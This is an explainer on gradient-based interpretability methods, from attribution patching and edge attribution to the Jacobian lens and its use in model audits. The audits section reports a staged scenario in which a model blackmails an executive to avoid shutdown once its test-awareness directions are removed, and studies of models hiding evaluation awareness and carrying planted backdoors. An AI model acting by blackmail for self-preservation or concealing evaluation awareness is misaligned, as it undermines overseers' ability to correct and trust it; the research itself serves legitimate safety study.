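If a component's activation is (1, 2) on the first prompt and (1.5, 1) on the second, and its gradient is (0.4, 0.3), the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1, so patching this component should lower L by about 0.1. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every component in the model.

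Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input at a hidden layer, with the second prompt as the baseline. It is exact if L changes linearly between a and a′.

### Saturation, cancellation and normalisation

Attention weights can make the gradient estimate far too small. Each weight depends on how well the query, a vector at the current position, matches the key, a vector at another position. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z) of the matching score z. If z moves from 10 to −10, the weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of about −1. The derivative at z = 10 is 0.000045, so the gradient estimate of the change is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.001.

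The estimate also depends on which prompt we start from. If z moves from 10 to 0, the weight falls by 0.5 and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0005. If z moves from 0 to 10, the weight rises by 0.5 and the gradient predicts a rise of 2.5, which is impossible for a weight that can't exceed 1.

Cancellation can also hide an important component. A component may affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the component drops out of the ranking.

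Normalisation causes errors in the gradient's prediction when patching changes the hidden state's direction a lot. In the earlier example, the final state (3, 4) gave a score of 0.85 and a gradient of (0.18, −0.14). Replacing the state with (3, −4) doesn't change the score, because the first component and the length stay the same. But the gradient predicts an increase of 8 × 0.136 = 1.09, which is more than the original score.

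Kramár and colleagues report Nanda's observation that patched and original activations tend to have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions. Like Ali and colleagues, Nanda recommended treating the divisor as a constant. The altered gradient, (0.28, 0), correctly predicts no change here and is exact for any replacement of the same length. It is less accurate when the length changes. Doubling the state to (6, 8) also leaves the score at 0.85, as the true gradient predicts, but the altered gradient predicts that it will double.

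### AtP*

AtP*, a method by Kramár and colleagues, addresses saturation and cancellation. To handle saturation, it recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. If, in the example, L rises by 3 for each unit increase in the attention weight, plain attribution patching predicts a change of −0.003 and the corrected version predicts −3. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

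To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a component in a ten-layer model has a true effect of 1, but its estimated direct effect of +5 and its estimated indirect effect of −5 through one later layer cancel to zero. Blocking that layer gives 5 and blocking any other gives 0, so the new estimate is 5/9 ≈ 0.56. This is still below the true effect, but it puts the component back in the ranking.

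They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using real patching to find which components mattered most. They then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the top components, including the passes used to check its candidates. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than methods that patch random subsets or blocks of components, and AtP* missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching did. Many of the components that the plain method missed were queries and keys whose attention weights changed a lot, as the saturation explanation predicts.

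The evidence for cancellation is more mixed. For the three neurons whose ranking improved most, Kramár and colleagues found ratios of direct effect to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, since other paths must have offset most of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of this correction, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair.

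Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts to work well. However, these tests measured how well the methods rank components, not how accurately they estimate effect sizes.

### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same estimate to the connections between components, called edges. An edge is the part of a component's input that comes from one earlier component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all edges by the absolute value of their estimated effect and keeps the top ones as a circuit, a small part of the model that should be enough to perform the task.

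EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. ACDC is a slower method that removes edges after actually patching them. Researchers had already worked out the circuits for all three tasks, one of which was completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

EAP did this despite poor estimates. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues conclude from the fitted line that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest errors, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to its replacement and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas the gradient captures only the initial slope.

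A rough estimate can still recover a circuit if it ranks the circuit's edges above the others. The human-made circuits may contain mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect test. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept worked better than EAP alone, which suggests the two methods are best used together.

The choice of L matters too. ACDC's developers recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the original activations is zero, and attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as the difference between two logits.

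EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs instead of using a single gradient. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The first, by Hanna and colleagues (2024), moves the input embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's. The second moves the activations, treating each layer separately, which takes more computation. In the sigmoid example, the average derivative at z = 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8 is 0.057, which predicts a change of −1.14. The true change is about −1, and the single gradient predicted −0.001.

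### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested, and does the same with part of each activation function. For example, the common activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor fixed.

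At x = 2, the factor is 0.977 and GELU's output is 1.95. If patching changes x to 0, the output falls by 1.95. RelP predicts exactly this, while the gradient, 1.085, predicts a fall of 2.17. If patching changes x to −2, the output falls by 2.00, but RelP predicts 3.91 and the gradient predicts 4.34. Holding the factor fixed therefore gives the exact effect of setting a unit's input to zero, but it can be badly wrong for other changes.

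The test of RelP used 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the effects of real patching. "AtP" means plain attribution patching, and "feed-forward" means the output of the feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention: AtP | RelP | Feed-forward: AtP | RelP |
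|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
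| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better than plain attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks, where the plain method was often poor. For attention outputs, the plain method was already good on most models.

For Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, even RelP's best correlation is only 0.62, so the estimates explain less than 40% of the variation in the true effects. With only one model of this size, it is hard to say whether size is the cause of the low correlation. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right magnitude, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

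Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use relevance propagation's rule for holding the attention weights fixed. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so the rule would make the estimated effect of every query and key zero.

They also used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

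### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark that compares such methods on the same models and tasks. Each method ranks a model's edges or components. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes from the ranking, replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a second prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference between the right and wrong answers remains. A value of 1 means the circuit produces the same difference as the whole model.

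One of the benchmark's scores measures how far the preserved fraction of the logit difference is from 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. If circuits of every size preserved half the logit difference, the score would be 0.5. The table shows this score for four of the benchmark's eleven combinations of model and task. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, "colours" has simple multiple-choice questions, and "science" has harder, school-level ones.

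| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

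Mueller and colleagues rank the inputs version of EAP-IG first overall. On this score its lead over plain EAP is small, averaging 0.068 against 0.075 across the eleven combinations. Its advantage is much clearer on the benchmark's other score, where it averages 1.56 against 0.93. That score increases as a circuit favors the right answer more strongly, even beyond the level of the whole model. Averaging gradients therefore seems most useful for finding the edges that help the model answer correctly.

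Actually patching each edge was the best method in the first column but far behind EAP in the next two. Mueller and colleagues suggest it fell behind partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. But a method that considers many edges at once did not come first either, so interactions between edges may not be the main reason.

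*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the second score rose from 1.85 with the inputs version of EAP-IG alone to 2.43 with this average.

Another team resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. With this and other changes to edge selection, the team's method matched or beat the inputs version of EAP-IG on the distance score in most of the combinations the team entered. It did much worse than plain EAP on the colours task in Llama-3.1 8B, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. So even the better methods need checking on each new model and task.

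### The detached Jacobian

Holding parts of the computation fixed can also turn a whole language model into a linear map that reproduces its output for one input. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses the fact that many operations in current models have the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. A(x) contains the attention weights in attention, the divisor in normalisation, and the value of the gate in a gated unit.

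Golden runs the model on a prompt, holds every A(x) at the value it had on that run, and computes the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input embeddings. This detached Jacobian J⁺ has one matrix for each input token, and the final output vector is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ

The method requires layers that add no constants. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum matched the real output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, near the limit of the computer's precision. The ordinary Jacobian times the embeddings was far from the real output. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used less precise arithmetic and reports larger errors, of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

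This accuracy applies only to the prompt that supplied the fixed values. For example, the gated unit f(x) = x × sigmoid(x) has a gate of 0.881 at x = 2, and holding that gate fixed gives the detached map 0.881x. The table compares this map with the usual linear approximation, which starts at f(2) and has the true derivative, 1.091, as its slope.

| x | True output | Detached map | Usual linear approximation |
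|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 | −2.60 |

Both approximations are exact at x = 2, but the usual one is more accurate for nearby inputs because it includes the change in the gate. Both are inaccurate at x = −2, where the gate has nearly closed.

The problem is clearest in attention. When z moves from 10 to −10, the attention weight changes by −1, but the gradient predicts a change of only −0.001. A map that holds attention weights fixed predicts no change, however much the query or key changes.

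Exact reconstruction is a weak test because many matrices pass it. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y exactly but contains no information about how the model would respond to a different input. The detached Jacobian contains more information because it comes from the model's weights. Golden found that, for the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", the Jacobian's strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

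Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away, but sees little need to explore nearby vectors that don't correspond to any word. That is reasonable for describing a single prediction. But to predict what happens when another word replaces "Marin", we would need a new detached Jacobian, and computing it requires running the model on the new prompt, which already gives us the new prediction.

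### When to run the intervention

Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as a way to rank components that takes little compute, before testing them causally. This works well when there are many small components and only a few are likely to matter. After ranking the 2.7 billion neuron activations in the Chinchilla example, a researcher could check the top thousand with a thousand forward passes. Ranking a component too high wastes one pass, but ranking one too low is a bigger problem because nobody will check it.

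Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed, without a separate run for every component.

They suggest using real patching from the start for whole layers or the residual stream. Replacing one of these states is a large change, so a linear estimate is less reliable, and there are far fewer of them to test. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens has only 1600 residual-stream states. For individual neurons, the estimate works better if it uses the activation after the nonlinearity, because the rest of the model then responds more linearly.

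To claim how large an effect is, a researcher also has to run the intervention, since even methods that rank components well can get the size wrong. For a claim about a group of components, the researcher has to patch the whole group at once, because one component can make up for the loss of another, like the two inputs in the saturation example.

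## One direction for a class from many gradients

A class-score gradient at a hidden layer is specific to one prompt and one position. To steer a model towards a class, or to monitor its hidden states for a concept, researchers need a single direction that works on new prompts. They can get one by combining the gradients from many prompts, but different ways of combining them can give completely different directions.

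### The mean gradient and the averaged outer product

For the score S = x₁² + x₂/2, the gradient is (2x₁, 0.5), which is (2, 0.5) at the input (1, 0) and (−2, 0.5) at (−1, 0). The mean of these two gradients is (0, 0.5). The large first components cancel, leaving only the part shared by both inputs. A step of length 0.1 in the mean's direction, (0, 1), raises the score by 0.05 from either input.

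The alternative is to average outer products. The outer product ggᵀ of a gradient with itself is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. It is the same for g and −g, so opposite gradients no longer cancel:

M = ½ [4, 1; 1, 0.25] + ½ [4, −1; −1, 0.25] = [4, 0; 0, 0.25]

For a unit vector v, the number vᵀMv is the average squared directional derivative along v. It is 4 along (1, 0) and 0.25 along (0, 1). The direction with the largest value is the top eigenvector of M, here (1, 0). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the score by about 0.2 at the first input but lowers it by about 0.2 at the second.

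The top eigenvector therefore shows what the score is most sensitive to, whatever the sign of the effect. In this example the score depends strongly on how far x₁ is from zero, which the mean gradient does not show at all. The mean gradient is better for raising the score on both inputs. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, since (−1, 0) is equally valid, so a researcher who wants to steer with it has to choose the sign some other way, for example from labelled data.

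M equals the outer product of the mean gradient with itself, here [0, 0; 0, 0.25], plus the covariance matrix of the gradients, here [4, 0; 0, 0]. The two methods therefore give nearly the same direction when the gradients vary little compared with their mean.

A direction's average derivative can be positive even if a small step along it lowers the class score at some inputs. For example, if the derivative is 1 at three inputs and −2 at a fourth, the average is 0.25.

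### Differentiating a trained predictor

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use the averaged outer product to find directions for concepts such as hallucination, toxicity and Shakespearean English. They don't differentiate any score of the language model itself. Instead, they train a separate predictor of the concept on the model's hidden states and differentiate that. At each layer, the method has five steps:

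1. Label some prompts 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they don't, and record the hidden state at the last token of each. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
2. Fit a predictor that compares a new hidden state with each recorded one, using a similarity that falls exponentially with distance.
3. Compute the predictor's gradient at every recorded state and average the outer products to get M.
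4. Refit the predictor, now measuring the distance between states x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), and repeat for several rounds.
5. Take the top eigenvector of the final M as the concept vector.

With the matrix M from the example, two states that differ by (1, 0) are at distance 2, while two that differ by (0, 1) are at distance 0.5. So each round stretches the space along the directions that most affected the previous predictor.

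To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues project the hidden states at every layer onto that layer's top eigenvectors and train a final predictor on these projections. On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, this method was 93.8% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-4o was 65.2% accurate when asked to judge the same answers. But the same procedure with logistic regression in both stages reached 93.5%, so the outer product added very little.

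The outer-product method helped more on some tasks. For detecting harmful requests to agents with Llama-3.3-70B, its best single layer had an F1 score (a measure that balances misses and false alarms) of 0.850, compared with 0.669 for linear regression. Combining layers raised linear regression's score to 0.825, which removed most of the gap. For detecting toxic chat with the same model, the best of these detectors used linear regression throughout.

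The outer product has a clearer advantage in steering. Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to restate Python programs while adding a vector for JavaScript at every layer, and GPT-4o rated the translations. The outer-product vectors did best overall, while vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, never produced a valid translation. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 passed at least five test cases. For translation between human languages, all the methods compared had similar ratings.

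They also steered questions about "Newton" towards either the physicist Isaac Newton or the American football player Cam Newton. Llama-3.1-8B's output described the football player's career when they used the outer-product vector for Cam Newton, but said that Newton invented the first baseball when they used the linear-regression vector. The researchers published few examples and tuned the steering strength for each method.

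The gradients come from the predictor, so they show what would change the predictor's output. Only a steering test can show whether the language model responds to the same direction. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions that detect a concept so often work for steering too.

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took the other route in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, differentiates the language model itself and uses a mean. In place of the Jacobian of a single prompt, which links layer ℓ to the last layer, it uses an average:

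J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The average includes later positions because a hidden state can affect words that the model writes much later. In "Paris is the capital of", "France" is unlikely to come right after "Paris", but it is the most likely next word after "of", four positions later.

Multiplying the transpose of J_ℓ by a token's unembedding vector u gives the J-lens vector of that token, J_ℓᵀu. There is one such vector for every token at every layer. To read a hidden state h, the lens treats J_ℓh as if it were the final hidden state, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

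lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, so if we ignore learned constants, the ranking depends only on the inner product of h with each token's vector.

Suppose two prompts have the Jacobians [1, 0; 1, −1] and [1, 0; 1, 3]. Their average is [1, 0; 1, 1]. If the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "France" and (3, 1) for "Spain", the J-lens vectors are (3, 2) and (4, 1). For the hidden state (2, 3), "France" scores 12 and "Spain" scores 11, before normalisation. The logit lens, which leaves out the Jacobian, gives "France" 8 and "Spain" 9, so it ranks "Spain" first.

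Gurnee and colleagues computed the average on 1000 text passages of 128 tokens each:

1. Run the model on a passage and store the hidden states.
2. For one component of the final state, start a backward pass with a derivative of 1 at every position. At each earlier layer and position t, the result is the summed effect on that component at all positions from t onwards.
3. Average these results over t, which gives one row of the matrix for each layer.
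4. Repeat for every component of the final state, and then average the matrices over all passages.

Each passage requires one backward pass per component, but each pass covers all layers, and many passes can run at once. After that, reading a hidden state takes one multiplication by J_ℓ and the usual output step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the published code skips the first 16 positions of each passage, which have atypical statistics because later positions attend to them heavily. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.

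With only 10 passages, the J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding known intermediate concepts, and more passages helped modestly.

### Averaging before the final normalisation

A J-lens vector is similar to the mean gradient of a token's score, but the two differ because the score also passes through the final normalisation, whose derivative varies from prompt to prompt. The J-lens averages the Jacobians without this step, then applies the token's unembedding vector to the average.

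Suppose a token has the unembedding vector (1, 0). One prompt ends in the final state (3, 4) and another in (3, −4), so the score's gradients at the last layer are (0.18, −0.14) and (0.18, 0.14). If the Jacobian from an earlier layer is [1, 0; 1, −1] for the first prompt and the identity matrix for the second, the gradients at that layer are (0.05, 0.14) and (0.18, 0.14), and their mean is about (0.11, 0.14). The average Jacobian is [1, 0; 0.5, 0], so the J-lens vector is (1, 0), about 50 degrees from the mean gradient.

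The gap has two causes. The part of the unembedding vector that the normalisation removes can vary together with the Jacobian, and prompts with large final states get less weight in a true mean gradient.

Averaging the Jacobians of the normalised final state would avoid this problem. Multiplying the transpose of that average by an unembedding vector gives the exact mean gradient of the token's logit, and the method still needs only one matrix per layer. The mean gradient is the right quantity for predicting the average effect of a small step on a logit. Whether a J-lens vector is good enough for reading and steering is an empirical question.

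### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens also uses one fixed map per layer, a matrix plus a constant vector, but this map is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with them. The J-lens uses only the effects of small changes on the later computation.

The difference is clearest when the model has to work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to answer "red". From early to late layers, the top J-lens token went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave meaningless fragments before 58%.

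Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts, covering two-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. They checked how high each lens ranked the known intermediate concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens did worst on average. It almost never ranked the concept highly for associations and rhymes, where it tended to show the upcoming punctuation mark or line break instead.

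The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The two tasks conflict because a map that predicts the answer early has less room on its list for the steps that lead to it.

None of the lenses gave readable lists in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the average Jacobian fails to find what is there. Even in the middle layers, some of the top tokens made no sense to them.

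### Removing and swapping concepts

A token can appear in a list even if the model doesn't use the corresponding direction. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues removed the intermediate concept's direction from the hidden state and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On the two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the probabilities about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

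They also exchanged one concept for another by writing the hidden state as a combination of the two concepts' J-lens vectors plus a remainder at right angles to both, then swapping the two coefficients. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

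Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computes the number of legs from the changed animal. If the "spider" swap instead changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

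A single vector also worked for several questions about the same concept. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept's vector was only weakly present, especially with numbers. The model may represent small numbers along directions that the J-lens vectors for those numbers don't capture.

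Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well, starting from concept vectors that don't depend on gradients. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with no negative weights, which accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In the test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, while the researchers swapped in a different item.

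They ran a similar test on two-step facts with a different set of concept vectors, using up to 25 J-lens vectors for each. The table gives the share of swaps that put the new item among the model's top five outputs, or made the new answer its top output.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
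| Rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The naming test favours the J-lens by design, because the J-lens vectors come from effects on output words. The researchers also made all the changes in that test the same size, which enlarged the J-lens part relative to the rest. The 59% therefore measures how effective the direction is rather than how much the small original part contributed. The two-step test is better evidence because the swapped concept is not the model's answer. Even in that test, changing the rest of the vector worked in 28% of cases, but most of that effect disappeared when the J-lens part could not change.

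Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step facts fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly dropped. These directions therefore matter for some kinds of reasoning, but much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on them.

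### Replication and use in audits

Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, reviewed the work publicly at Anthropic's request and replicated many of the experiments with two students. They computed a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short passages. Nanda thinks the swaps on two-step problems are strong evidence that the lens finds intermediate results, though only approximately. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the alternative explanation for the "spider" result is harder to rule out there.

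Nanda's group also found Chinese tokens such as "what does it mean" in the lens lists for ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. The result is preliminary, since subtracting a vector can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways.

Nanda recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but is less confident in using it to confirm them, because nobody has measured its false positive rate well. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored a fabricated search result without saying why. The J-lens list at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken the text for an attempt to plant instructions. An auditor could then test that explanation.

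In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for these and similar tokens, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

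Nanda objects that the removal may just have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would change the rest of its reasoning. The original runs partly address this objection, because the model attempted no blackmail even in the 29% of them (about 50 runs) that didn't mention a test. Not mentioning a test therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause blackmail.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lens can detect when a model has recognised a particular prompt as an evaluation without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They used the presence or absence of the sign to label each response, then tried to predict that label from hidden states recorded before the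 sign appeared.

None of the 22 ways of scoring the J-lens output was consistently better than chance. These scores were based on the total probability the J-lens gave to words about evaluation, words about real use and unrelated control words. Ten linear probes and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states also failed to beat chance consistently.

This is strong evidence against using the lens as a ready-made detector, but the setting differs from the blackmail scenario. When a system prompt reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but only 0.2% of answers to staged scenarios about misbehaving agents. The sign therefore mostly marks prompts that look like test questions, not ones that seem fictional. Donnelly and colleagues also computed the lens on the original model and applied it to the retrained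 one, so the lens contained no information about the sign's meaning.

### Which directions survive the averaging

The cancellation in the two-gradient example also happens in the J-lens, where a direction can have opposite effects at different positions or in different prompts. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues expressed this as an exact formula. For a unit vector v, the length of J_ℓv is a product of three factors:

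‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_lag × ρ_context

Here a is the average size of the effect of a small step along v. The factor ρ_lag is 1 if the effect points the same way at all later positions and smaller if its direction varies. The factor ρ_context measures the same agreement between prompts.

Suppose the effects lie along a single line, with values 4 and 2 at two later positions in one prompt, and 1 and −3 in another. Their average size is 2.5. The averages for the two prompts are 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so ρ_lag is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so ρ_context is 1/2 = 0.5. The product is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, much less than the average size of 2.5.

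The lens therefore favours directions with large and consistent effects, such as those representing the topic of a text, over directions whose effects change from word to word. The formula also helps explain how J-lens vectors can matter so much while accounting for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states, because none of its three factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along v.

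Ostrow and colleagues checked the prediction on four open language models, using text not used to compute the lens. The leading directions of the average Jacobian had larger and more consistent effects than random ones. The team also varied the size and consistency of the effects separately in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, and the lens's ranking of the hidden variables changed largely as predicted.

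They also propose lenses that weight effects by distance before averaging them, to pick up information that changes quickly, such as syntax. So far they have tested this only on artificial sequences. Their formula describes the strongest directions of the matrix as a whole, while a particular token's vector is a mixture of them.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B to see which pairs dominate the average. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these linked a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or depended on many earlier ones.

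They then recomputed the lens from the strongest pairs only. To compare versions, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The average count over six tasks was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20% and 16.5 with the strongest 1%. Using only each position's effects on itself gave 17.1, and using only its effects on other positions gave 15.0, so both kinds of effect seem to help. Filtering slightly lowered the count for two-step facts, however, from 16.6 to 16.4.

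Yan and colleagues also offer an explanation for the unreadable early layers. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the later states. They estimate that the error from non-normal hidden states and from the curvature of the network's function is greatest in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues object to relying on the normal distribution because a few components of real hidden states are far larger than the rest.

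### Lenses for groups of hidden states

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens reduces cancellation by averaging within groups. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and sums the eight averages with fitted weights. It also replaces the ordinary backward pass with one based on layer-wise relevance propagation, to reduce noise.

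The weights may be negative, which moves the result further from a mean gradient. If the gradients (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5) belong to different clusters, weights of ½ and ½ give the mean, (0, 0.5), while weights of ½ and −½ give (2, 0). Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights that best reveal the intermediate step in practice questions, such as identifying the heart as the organ that pumps blood. The J++-lens therefore depends on both labelled tasks and the model's derivatives.

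The paper tested both lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's weights, translated them into tokens with each lens and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. The word's median rank across layers was better with the J-lens than with the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. Its rank over all layers combined seldom improved, because the J-lens also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

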